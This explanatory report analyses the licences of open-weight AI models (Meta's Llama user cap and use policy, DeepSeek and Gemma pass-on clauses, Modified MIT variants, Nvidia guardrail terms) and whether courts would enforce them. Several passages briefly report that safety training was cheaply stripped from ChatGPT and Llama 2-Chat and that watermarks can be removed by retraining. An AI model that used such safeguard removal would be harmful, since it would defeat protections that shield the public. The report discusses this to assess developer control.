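# Licence terms of open-weight AI models and the control developers keep after release

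## What does a developer give up when it publishes a model's weights?

An AI model such as a chatbot is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions are good, so they end up holding what the model has learned. Some developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, post the file on a public website for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

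The best-known open-weight models usually come with a licence. Some licences allow nearly anything, while others forbid certain uses, exclude very large companies, or require credit or payment. Once other people have the weights, it is far from clear how much control the licence gives the developer over what they do with them.

### The file and the software that runs it

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe a model's weights as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, that give the formula for turning an input into an output. Using them requires separate inference software, which runs a user's question through the weights and returns an answer. A developer that published the weights but held back this software would protect little, because anyone competent who has the weights can usually write a replacement, though very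 small differences from the original sometimes spoil the results. The weights are the expensive part to make, and copying them costs almost nothing.

A person with a copy of a model has custody of it, meaning physical possession and the practical ability to run, copy and alter it. A small model runs on a laptop. The largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.AI. Many people who use a large open-weight model therefore rent access from a hosting company, which runs the model on its own computers. In that case the hosting company, rather than the customer, has custody.

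### Hosted and downloadable models compared

When a developer hosts its own model, every request passes through its machines, usually through an API (an interface that other programs use to send requests). The developer can therefore monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once someone downloads a copy of the model, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

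| | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The developer can log each request | Nothing travels back to the developer |
| Cutting off a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Changing the model | One update reaches everyone | The developer can offer a new version; holders may ignore it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete its own download page; other copies remain |
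| Charging | The developer bills for use | The holder pays only for computers, unless a licence demands more |

The left-hand column slightly overstates the advantages of hosting. Monitoring means reading material that customers may consider confidential, and a developer that sees every request may still know little about what its customers do with the answers. A hosted model's safeguards are not secure either. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar spent on OpenAI's customisation service produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails. OpenAI could at least detect such a customer and close the account. Toh and Jain cite a comparable result for a downloadable model, in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Meta had no account to close, and anyone who made such a version could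 pass it on to people with no technical skill.

The right-hand column also needs qualifying, because a developer can still learn something about how its model is used after release. It can examine the altered versions that people post publicly, and it can study abuse of similar hosted models and guess that the same thing is happening elsewhere. Engineers have also tried to build in watermarks, which mark the text or images a model generates, and fingerprints, which let someone trace an altered model back to its source. Tse and colleagues judge both harder to sustain once the weights are public, since a holder can run the model without the marking software or remove a built-in mark with further training. These methods may reveal a kind of misuse or an openly advertised product, but they will rarely reveal what a private user does on a private machine.

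The developer also gives up the ability to fix a flaw once for everybody, as it can with a hosted model. It can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and products that businesses built on the old version also have the flaw.

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore places the critical boundary at the moment the weights become publicly available, although there are many levels of access on either side of it. Before then, the developer has many options for controlling access. GLM-5.3, for example, was first tested by vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered more widely and through an API, and its full weights were published only after the safety evaluations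 were complete. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved applicants. Fewer people then hold the weights, but each of them can do everything in the right-hand column.

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its control over its own service. Z.AI, for example, can publish a model and also sell access to it from its own servers, where it keeps every power it had before. It cannot extend those powers to copies on other people's machines.

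### Owning, holding, running and vetoing

"Control" of a model can mean several things. An owner holds whatever legal rights exist in the weights. A custodian has a copy of them. An operator decides from day to day when the model runs, on what material, with what settings, and what records are kept. Someone with a veto can prevent a use by refusing it.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on data centres and networks, makes a similar distinction between formal control over ownership and access rights and the ability to observe, decide and act in practice. An operator can own the equipment and still depend on outsiders to run it. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model gives up no legal rights merely by letting people download the file, but it takes no part in running their copies.

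Suppose a hospital rents an open-weight model from a hosting company. The developer owns whatever rights exist in the weights, the hosting company holds the weights and runs the model, and the hospital's staff decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers. If the hospital breaks the rules, the hosting company can cut it off in minutes. The developer can do so only by persuading the hosting company or getting a court to compel it. If the hospital instead downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, no hosting company is involved, and the developer has only the hospital to persuade or take to court.

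Supervisors outside the industry face the same difficulty. Once weights are public, there is "no company for a supervisor to sit inside", as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it. A government can act through the company that hosts a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from a US directive of June 2026 that the authorities can have a model withdrawn from its commercial interface at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer. Suppliers can also restrict how governments use their models. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign that a supplier's rules can begin to shape what a state can do. It recommends that the state own the surrounding system, which decides how models are used and overridden, and treat each supplier's model as replaceable. On this view,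 controlling how a model is used matters more than owning it, and having custody of the model is the most direct way to gain that control.

### Licences, conditions and promises

A licence is permission to do something that a rights holder could otherwise forbid. For software, the right is normally copyright, since copying a program without permission infringes it. Licences for model weights follow the same design, although it is doubtful that copyright covers weights at all.

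A licence term can be a condition or a promise, which American lawyers call a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a person who breaks it may have no permission left and may be infringing copyright. A person who breaks a promise about their behaviour breaches the contract but keeps the permission.

Jacobsen wrote software for controlling model trains and released it for free under a licence that let users copy and modify it if they met certain requirements. *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (Berquist, 2008) describes how Katzer copied files from the software without noting his changes or including the licence information. A US appeals court held that the requirements were conditions of the licence, so breaching them could support a copyright claim. According to Out-Law News, the court also rejected the argument that a free licence involves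 no economic interests for copyright to protect.

The other case concerned World of Warcraft, an online game whose terms banned bots, programs that play on a person's behalf. Its publisher, Blizzard, argued that players who used a bot lost their licence and infringed copyright merely by loading the game into their computers' memory. The court disagreed because it read the ban as a promise rather than a condition. Reed Smith (2010), a law firm, notes a further reason, which is that the ban had no real connection to the rights that copyright protects. According to a summary of the case on Mondaq, a limit on distributing copies would be a condition, for example, while a rule against harassing other players would be a promise.

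In a model licence, "you may pass on copies provided that you include this notice" looks like a condition, while "you agree not to write spam with this model" looks more like a promise. The distinction determines whom the developer can pursue. A developer can bring a copyright claim against anyone who copies without permission, including a stranger who got the file from a friend. But a contract claim, as Henderson and Lemley stress, binds at most the people who dealt with the developer, and weights are easily passed on to others.

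### Permissive, responsible and company licences

Permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from ordinary software and allow nearly any use as long as people preserve the notices. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, allow free sharing but ban a list of harmful uses and require everyone who passes the model on to impose the same bans. Other licences are written by the companies themselves, and the best known is Meta's for its Llama models. Some of these look permissive at a glance, such as the "Modified MIT License" on certain Kimi and Mistral models, but the analyst firm RedMonk objects in *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) that the modifications leave it neither open source nor MIT.

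*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies the licences of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, as of January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, and 17.8% had customised licences, including RAILs, with a built-in acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses). Only 15% had no explicit licence. RedMonk scanned all of the site's roughly 2.9 million models and found that almost 70% had none. The two counts are consistent if popular models come from organisations with lawyers and less popular ones come from people who never considered licensing.

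A developer cannot easily combine a permissive licence with a list of banned uses. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and sets out a complete list of conditions for redistribution, and Chae and colleagues think it leaves no room for limits on use. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0, but neither the licence nor the documentation on Hugging Face mentions the policy. A downloader may never learn that it exists, and a court would have little reason to treat it as binding.

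### Why a restricted licence is not open source

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of "open source", objects to the common practice of calling all of these models open source. Under its *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of endeavour. The stated purpose of the second rule is to stop licence traps that keep commercial users out. The rules also bar a licence from writing export laws into its own terms, though it may warn users about them.

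When Meta described Llama 2 as open source in 2023, the organisation replied that Meta was confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It also defended its refusal to make exceptions for well-meant bans, arguing that nobody can know in advance what a use will lead to. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reports that it gave the example of the Linux kernel, which came to be used in medical devices, aircraft and rockets, and said that Meta's policy would rule out uses in critical infrastructure that might do a lot of good. This is a fair objection to lists of banned uses drawn up in advance, but it does not address the uses that everybody agrees are harmful, which are mostly what people who write RAILs have in mind.

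The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires more than a free licence. The developer must also release the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. A model released as weights alone under Apache 2.0 therefore has an open-source licence but does not meet the definition.

The term "open-weight" has two meanings. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers adopted labels under which "Open Weights AI" means only models under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" means models with restricted uses. Researchers commonly use the term more loosely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies it to any model whose weights are available to download or run locally, whatever the licence. The looser meaning is more useful for questions of control, because the file runs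 just as well under either kind of licence.

### Four tests of control

What the developer still has after release is its residual control, and four questions measure it:

- Can the developer detect a use?
- Can it bind the user in law?
- Can it stop the use?
- Can it collect money from it?

A developer keeps most of the control over a model that runs on its own servers. It sees the requests, customers accept terms when they open an account, and the company that bills them can close the account.

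Once a model has been downloaded, its developer may have one kind of control over its use without having the others. If a gang uses the model to write fraudulent messages, the developer will probably never learn of it, and a licence that forbids fraud will not stop the messages. If a telephone company builds the same model into a service for fifty million customers, the developer can read about it in the news, and the company may well agree to pay because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. But the developer still cannot turn the service off, and it may find that the company got the weights from a third party and never agreed to any terms.

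## What do the licences forbid and demand?

Since Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta has released its Llama models under its own Llama Community License, which excludes only companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Everyone else can build services on the models without asking Meta first, but must respect a list of banned uses, credit Meta and follow some naming rules.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. The grant is made under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", so it does not depend on copyright alone. People accept the terms by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the model. They own the changes they make to the model, and they promise to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over what they did with it.

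### The 700-million-user cap

The user cap has the same wording in Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 4, apart from the version's name. It applies if the licensee and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release date. A company above that number must request a licence from Meta, which may refuse for any reason, and it has no rights under the standard licence in the meantime.

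Meta counts the users of everything a licensee and its affiliates offer, whether or not the product contains AI. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists people who use an internet service, a software application or a hardware device as examples. A television manufacturer would therefore count the people who watch its televisions.

Each version's release date determines which month is used for counting, so the date matters as much as the number. The table below applies the cap to two invented companies, one growing and one shrinking.

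| Version | Release date | Month that counts | Growing company | Shrinking company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | June 2023 | 400 million: standard licence | 900 million: must ask Meta |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | March 2024 | 550 million: standard licence | 800 million: must ask Meta |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | June 2024 | 600 million: standard licence | 760 million: must ask Meta |
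| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | August 2024 | 650 million: standard licence | 720 million: must ask Meta |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | March 2025 | 750 million: must ask Meta | 600 million: standard licence |

If the growing company reaches a billion users in 2026, it may still use Llama 3.2 without Meta's permission, because only its August 2024 count of 650 million matters for that version. It needs permission for Llama 4. The shrinking company may use Llama 4 freely but still needs permission for Llama 3.2, however few users it has left. A start-up founded after a version's release had no users in the month that counts, so it can never exceed that version's cap by growing.

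Companies therefore do not have to worry that they will lose a model they have built on if they become successful. In effect, the clause applies to a fixed set of companies that were already very large on release day. Fortune (2023) read it this way when Llama 2 came out, noting that the relevant month was June, and described the clause as a move to lock out rivals.

Many summaries wrongly treat the cap of 700 million users as a continuing threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, tells readers that the standard Llama 3 licence does not apply if they had more than 700 million users "last month". SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* defines the measure as a product's unique users in the previous calendar month, and gives the example of the Korean company's T phone app, which has 5 million users. The guide is also wrong to count the users of one app, since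 Meta counts all of a company's products together. Treating the cap as continuing makes no difference to a company of that size, but it might lead the growing company in the table to abandon Llama 3.2 for no reason.

### When a platform above the cap buys a small licensee

If a social network with two billion users buys a start-up that has used Llama 3.2 since its release, the licence does not make clear whether the start-up keeps its rights to the model. Meta does not define "affiliate" or say when two companies must be affiliated for their users to be counted together. The more natural reading of "on the Llama 3.2 version release date" is that the start-up keeps its licence, because it had no large affiliate in August 2024 and so passed the 700-million-user test. Meta could reply that the network is an affiliate now and had far more than 700 million users in August 2024.

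It may also matter whether the network buys the start-up's shares or its files. If it buys the shares, the start-up is still the same legal person and nobody has to transfer a licence. If it buys the files and moves them into its own business, it needs its own licence because Meta's grant is "non-transferable", and the network was over the cap on release day.

A network that keeps the start-up as a separate subsidiary must then work out what the subsidiary may share with it. The cap does not apply to anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product". Meta does not define this phrase, but it probably covers a finished photo-editing app that contains a Llama model, and probably not a bare copy of the weights. The exception mainly lets a very large company buy software from a small one without checking whether it contains Llama.

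### Banned uses

The Llama licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) by reference, which makes the policy binding. It lists about two dozen banned uses, and licensees agree not to engage in them or allow others to. Many of these uses are illegal almost everywhere, such as terrorism, human trafficking, fraud and malware.

The bans on lawful activity matter more, because they prohibit things the law allows. They cover military uses, espionage, the nuclear industry, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants Llama to help manage a city's grid, which the policy forbids. The company could still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

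Some of the bans are very broad. Users may not represent Llama's output as human-generated, which could cover a customer who signs a letter that Llama drafted. Meta's definition of disinformation includes false material that misleads people, even if nobody intended it to. Users also may not intentionally remove the model's safety measures. Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat by cheaply retraining it, and anyone who did the same to Llama 4 would probably be in breach.

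Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others to ask for permission if the policy forbids what they want to do, and it considers these requests case by case. It also asks the public to report violations and unlicensed uses. It has to rely on such reports because, as its FAQ states, it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model that someone else runs.

Chae and colleagues compared the policies of Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five forbid harm to others, breaking the law and deception, and each adds other bans. For example, Google's policy for Gemma covers sexually explicit material, and Stable Diffusion's licence restricts medical and legal uses. A company that combines several models therefore has to check the policy for each one.

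### European licensees

Meta grants no licence for some Llama models to individuals who live in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion appears in the acceptable use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

The rule depends on where the licensee is based rather than where anyone uses the model. Meta works through several cases in its FAQ:

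- An American company may sell a product containing a multimodal Llama model to customers in France, and they may use it.
- The same company may have developers in its Paris office work on the model.
- One of those developers may use the model at work but not for a personal project at home.
- A French company may not use the model, but its American subsidiary may, provided the French parent takes no part in developing or distributing the product.

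A reader who looked only at the licence would miss the exclusion, because the main agreement grants rights to everyone and the exclusion comes at the end of a separate document about harmful uses.

### Credit, names and training on outputs

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required little credit. People who passed on the model had to include the agreement and a short copyright notice. Llama 3's licence added that anyone who distributes the model or offers a product containing it must display a "Built with" line, which now reads "Built with Llama".

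The line crediting Llama must be prominent. Meta says in its FAQ that an "about" page mentioning Llama in its first few sentences is acceptable, but a four-page article mentioning it only on the last page or in a footnote is not.

The rule on training other models has changed more. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except the same Llama version and its derivatives. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a lawyer's comparison published by kemitchell, shows that Meta deleted this ban in July 2024. Meta kept the requirement, added in Llama 3, to put its brand in the new model's name.

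A company that has Llama 3 write a hundred thousand practice questions and trains its own model on them breaches the licence. The licences for Llama 3.1 and later allow this, but if the company distributes the new model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". Because the new model may contain none of Llama's weights, Meta does not also require the "Built with Llama" line. If the company keeps the model private, it does not have to credit Meta.

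Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models have such names. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, the company began releasing altered versions of Llama in September 2024, with names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. The Nemotron model it released in August 2025 was trained from scratch and does not have "Llama" in its name.

### Termination

Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches any of its terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. The agreement does not require Meta to give a warning or time to fix the breach. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps these terms unchanged, along with the choice of California law and courts.

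Anyone who sues Meta or another party, alleging that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property, automatically loses the Llama licence on the day they file the claim. A newspaper that used Llama in its newsroom would have to stop using it before suing Meta over articles in the training data, if the suit alleged that the model or its output infringed the newspaper's copyright.

### Passing the bans on

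A ban on harmful uses has limited value if it binds only the first person to download the model. Some developers therefore add a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same bans on the recipient.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023) set strict terms for passing on the bans in its October 2023 licence. Anyone who distributes the model must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs its use, give notice of them and supply a copy of the licence. People who alter the model may release the result under their own licence, but it must contain at least the same bans.

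The definitions make the clause broad. Distribution includes running the model on a server and selling access, so a hosting company must bind its customers to the bans too. A derivative model includes one trained on DeepSeek's output to perform similarly, even if the two share no weights. The bans include military use "in any way" and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights.

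Suppose a software company alters this DeepSeek model and supplies it to a bank, which uses it to reject loan applicants automatically. If the software company put the bans in its contract with the bank, it can take action against the bank. If it left them out, it has breached its own licence from DeepSeek. Each party in the chain has a contract with the next, so the system depends on every party including the bans and being willing to enforce them.

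Llama's terms are weaker here. Licensees must supply a copy of the agreement and must not "allow others" to break the policy, but Meta does not require them to write the bans into their own contracts.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* contain a pass-on clause very similar to DeepSeek's. The terms cover Gemma models released before Gemma 4, wherever the user got them. If Google terminates the licence for a breach, the user must delete every copy of the model and of any derivative. Google and DeepSeek both reserve the right to restrict use remotely, though it is unclear how they could do so on someone else's computer.

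Under the clause, a developer's terms can also apply to a rival's product. Nvidia built its Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety model, which screens text and images, by altering Google's Gemma 3. Nvidia publishes the model under a permissive licence, but users must also follow Google's terms and list of prohibited uses.

### Two licences called "Modified MIT"

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI and the French developer Mistral AI have each added one restriction to the short, permissive MIT licence. Both call the result a "Modified MIT License" and use a figure of $20 million a month, but the restrictions have little in common.

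Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) requires a company to display "Kimi K2" prominently on the user interface of any commercial product that uses the Kimi K2 model or a derivative, if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The threshold applies to each product separately, so a very large company could use Kimi K2 in a minor product without displaying the name. Meta's licence, by contrast, counts all of a company's users. Moonshot does not tie the test to a release date, so the duty begins when a product passes either figure.

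The display costs nothing, but it shows customers and competitors whose model a product is built on. Moonshot states no penalty for leaving it out. It also put the requirement at the end of the licence, after the disclaimer of liability, rather than among the conditions at the top. A court might therefore treat it as a promise rather than a condition, which would give Moonshot only a contract claim. The terms for the later Kimi K3 also place requirements on hosting companies.

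Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) instead grants no rights to a company whose "global consolidated monthly revenue" was above $20 million in the preceding month. Such a company must negotiate a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or pay to use the model on Mistral's own servers.

This threshold applies continuously, as people wrongly believe the Llama licence's does. A company that had $19 million in revenue in May and $21 million in June loses its rights in July, even if it has been using the model for a year. The threshold is also far lower than Meta's in practice, since many companies with no consumer products have revenue above $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. It also covers derivatives, so a large company cannot avoid it by downloading a copy that someone else has modified.

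### Recent changes at the main developers

Several developers have recently moved to permissive licences for some of their models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, after more than 400 million downloads of the earlier ones. Google said developers should be able to build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", a phrase that fairly describes the earlier Gemma terms.

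Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough to run locally. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, also saw an improvement. She noted that the new licence has no commercial restrictions, although Meta has still not released the training data and code.

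Alibaba, by contrast, restricts its largest model. It released the small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, but eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, has a custom licence with thresholds for businesses. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), a $50 million revenue limit applies to companies that compete with Alibaba in hosting models or selling coding assistants. If so, the limit would not apply to a car manufacturer with far higher revenue. Qwen3.8-Max is also the more commercially valuable of the two models, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks it second among open models on a leading index of model performance.

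Mistral's licences vary by model, so a user has to check each one. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists older models under Apache 2.0 alongside others under research or "non-production" licences. All the models in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), including the largest, were released under Apache 2.0 in December. The model in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) followed in April under a Modified MIT licence.

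Nvidia's terms are the most confusing because two of its licences have similar names but different rules. Under the Open Model License, last revised by NVIDIA in October 2025, users automatically lose all rights if they disable a model's safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Nvidia may also update the terms to comply with the law, and users must then accept the new version or stop using the model. The Open Model Agreement from NVIDIA (2026) has no rule about guardrails. Its grant is irrevocable, except that it ends if the user brings a copyright or patent claim over the model.

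Since June 2026 Nvidia has released its newest Nemotron language models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive model licence, but it has not changed the licences of the older ones. Nvidia counts at least six licences across the Nemotron family, and its own web pages name three for one document-reading model. Several models come with only a link to terms on another website, so the terms can change without any visible change to the model's files.

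### The terms side by side

The table sets out the main restrictions, what triggers each one and what the developer states will happen to someone who does not comply.

| Licence | Trigger | Demand | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4: user cap | More than 700 million monthly users, with affiliates, in the month before release | Request a separate licence | No rights until Meta grants them |
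| Meta, Llama 4: credit | Distributing the model or a product that contains it | Include the agreement; display "Built with Llama" | Meta may terminate; user must delete the model |
| Meta, Llama 4: naming | Distributing a model trained or improved with Llama or its output | Begin the model's name with "Llama" | Meta may terminate; user must delete the model |
| Meta, Llama 4: use policy | Any use | Avoid the banned uses | Meta may terminate; user must delete the model |
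| Google, Gemma before version 4 | Any use, sharing or hosting | Avoid the banned uses and pass the bans on | Google may terminate; user must delete the model and derivatives |
| DeepSeek, 2023 licence | Any use, sharing or hosting | Avoid the banned uses and pass the bans on | DeepSeek may restrict use; no termination clause for breach |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | A product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" | None |
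| Mistral AI, Modified MIT | Company revenue above $20 million in the preceding month | Buy a licence or use Mistral's servers | No rights under the licence |
| NVIDIA, Open Model License | Disabling a safety guardrail | Put a similar one in its place | Rights end automatically |

None of these licences sets a fine or fee for a breach. In most of them, the harshest penalty is that the developer withdraws permission to use the model, though the user would still have the file.

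### How common the restrictions are

Most popular models come with none of these restrictions. The January 2026 count by Chae and colleagues put 307 of 500 models (61.4%) in the permissive group, 223 of them under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. The rest divide as follows:

- 89 models (17.8%) have custom licences that include a use policy, such as Llama's, DeepSeek's and the RAILs.
- 17 models (3.4%) are Gemma models, which the researchers counted separately because Google publishes its list of prohibited uses as a separate policy.
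- 75 models (15%) have no explicit licence.
- The remaining 12 models (2.4%) have other licences. The researchers kept partly restrictive ones, such as Modified MIT, out of the permissive group.

The documentation of about one model in five mentions a use policy. The share would be much higher if it included the 96 Qwen models, whose documentation omits Alibaba's usage policy.

The permissive group is also slightly too large. It includes ten models under Nvidia's open licences, at least one of which ends a user's rights if they disable a guardrail. Without those ten models, the permissive share would be 59.4%. The group also includes eight models under Creative Commons licences, and some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use.

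The count weights every model equally, whether it is a small text-sorting tool or a leading chatbot, and it predates Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-Max. A company choosing among the most capable models may meet restrictions more often than the 61.4% suggests, since Alibaba reserved its custom terms for its largest model and released the small one under Apache 2.0.

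## Would a court enforce the terms?

The usual penalty for breaking a model licence is losing permission to use the model. That matters in court only if the user needed permission, which is doubtful for model weights. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, think a developer would probably have no copyright claim. It would have to sue for breach of contract instead, but it could bring that claim against few of the people who hold the model, and the claim may conflict with federal law. They do not think every term would fail. When they wrote in 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over a breach of its harmful-use terms, so their argument rests on cases about telephone listings, song lyrics and social media posts.

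### Is there any copyright to license?

American copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared the user of an AI system to someone who instructs a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights, because a developer chooses the training data and the method, but nobody decides that a particular number in the fifth matrix of the third layer should be 0.1. They add that weights are a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the Copyright Act excludes procedures and methods of operation from protection.

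A developer could reply that people who download a model copy the whole file exactly. Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. But object code is translated from source code that programmers wrote, and weights have no human-written original.

A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but most developers collect that data automatically from the web, and taking nearly everything available is not a creative choice. The developer could also argue that the model stores texts the developer wrote, but this would help the writers who are suing AI companies on the ground that models contain copies of their books. Copyright probably does protect the inference software, but users can easily replace it.

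In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-railway case, the trial court treated Katzer's breach purely as a matter of contract, and the appeals court vacated that decision, as the digital-rights group EFF reported at the time. But according to Mondaq's *Open source software licenses are entitled to copyright protection*, nobody disputed that Jacobsen owned the copyright, and Katzer admitted copying the code.

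Stanford CIS (2008), an internet law centre, lists some of the interests in free software that the appeals court thought worth protecting, including drawing visitors to the owner's website and telling later users who created the original. Meta's "Built with Llama" requirement serves similar interests, so Meta would have a good chance of enforcing it in court if copyright covered the weights. If copyright does not cover them, users do not need Meta's permission under copyright law, and Meta cannot enforce the requirement by withdrawing that permission. The same problem affects the notice requirements in the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, and Henderson and Lemley regret that open-source licences may not work for models.

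### Who has agreed to a contract?

A contract claim does not require copyright, but it does require agreement, which is easy to show in American courts. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) notes that courts treat online terms as contracts, and quotes Lemley's earlier finding that every court to consider the question had enforced terms that users accepted by clicking "I agree". It does not matter that hardly anyone reads the terms; the paper cites a study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened them.

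The federal appeals court for California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit, distinguished three kinds of online terms in 2025:

- Clickwrap terms, which a user must actively accept, are enforceable.
- Browsewrap terms, which merely appear somewhere on a site, are not.
- Sign-in-wrap terms, which a notice near a button mentions, fall somewhere in between.

Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source must now accept clickwrap terms. But other people upload copies that anyone can download without agreeing to anything. Meta tries to cover these downloaders with a licence term that treats use of the model as acceptance. If they have never seen the licence, this looks much like browsewrap.

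In 2024 Meta lost a case on a similar point against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. Meta claimed that Bright Data had breached its terms by gathering public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in to an account governed by those terms.

Privity, the rule that a contract binds only those who agreed to it, is a particular problem for open-weight models because their licences generally allow sharing. Someone who passes on a copy of Llama with the licence attached has done nothing wrong. If they leave it out, Meta has a claim against them, but that does not make the recipient a party to the contract.

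### When does copyright law override a contract?

Even a person who clicked "I agree" may have a defence called preemption. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. Most courts ask whether the contract claim requires proof of something that a copyright claim does not, and whether this makes it a different kind of claim. The answer depends partly on where the case is heard, because the regional appeals courts, called circuits, disagree.

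ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a licence in the box that barred commercial use. Zeidenberg bought it and sold access to the listings online. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, enforced the licence. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the parties who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. On this view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract. Many courts have followed *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*.

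The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, which took visitors away from Genius. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its website's terms. Google said it had paid the lyrics' owners. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs.

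*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X sued under its terms because the copyright in the posts belonged to its users. Judge Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption. He found that it would, for three reasons:

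- X had only a non-exclusive licence from its users, so it had no right to keep others from copying their posts.
- The terms would leave people no room for fair use, the copying that copyright law allows without permission.
- The terms would also lock up material that Congress had left free, such as user names and likes.

Alsup objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He said he was not concerned with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

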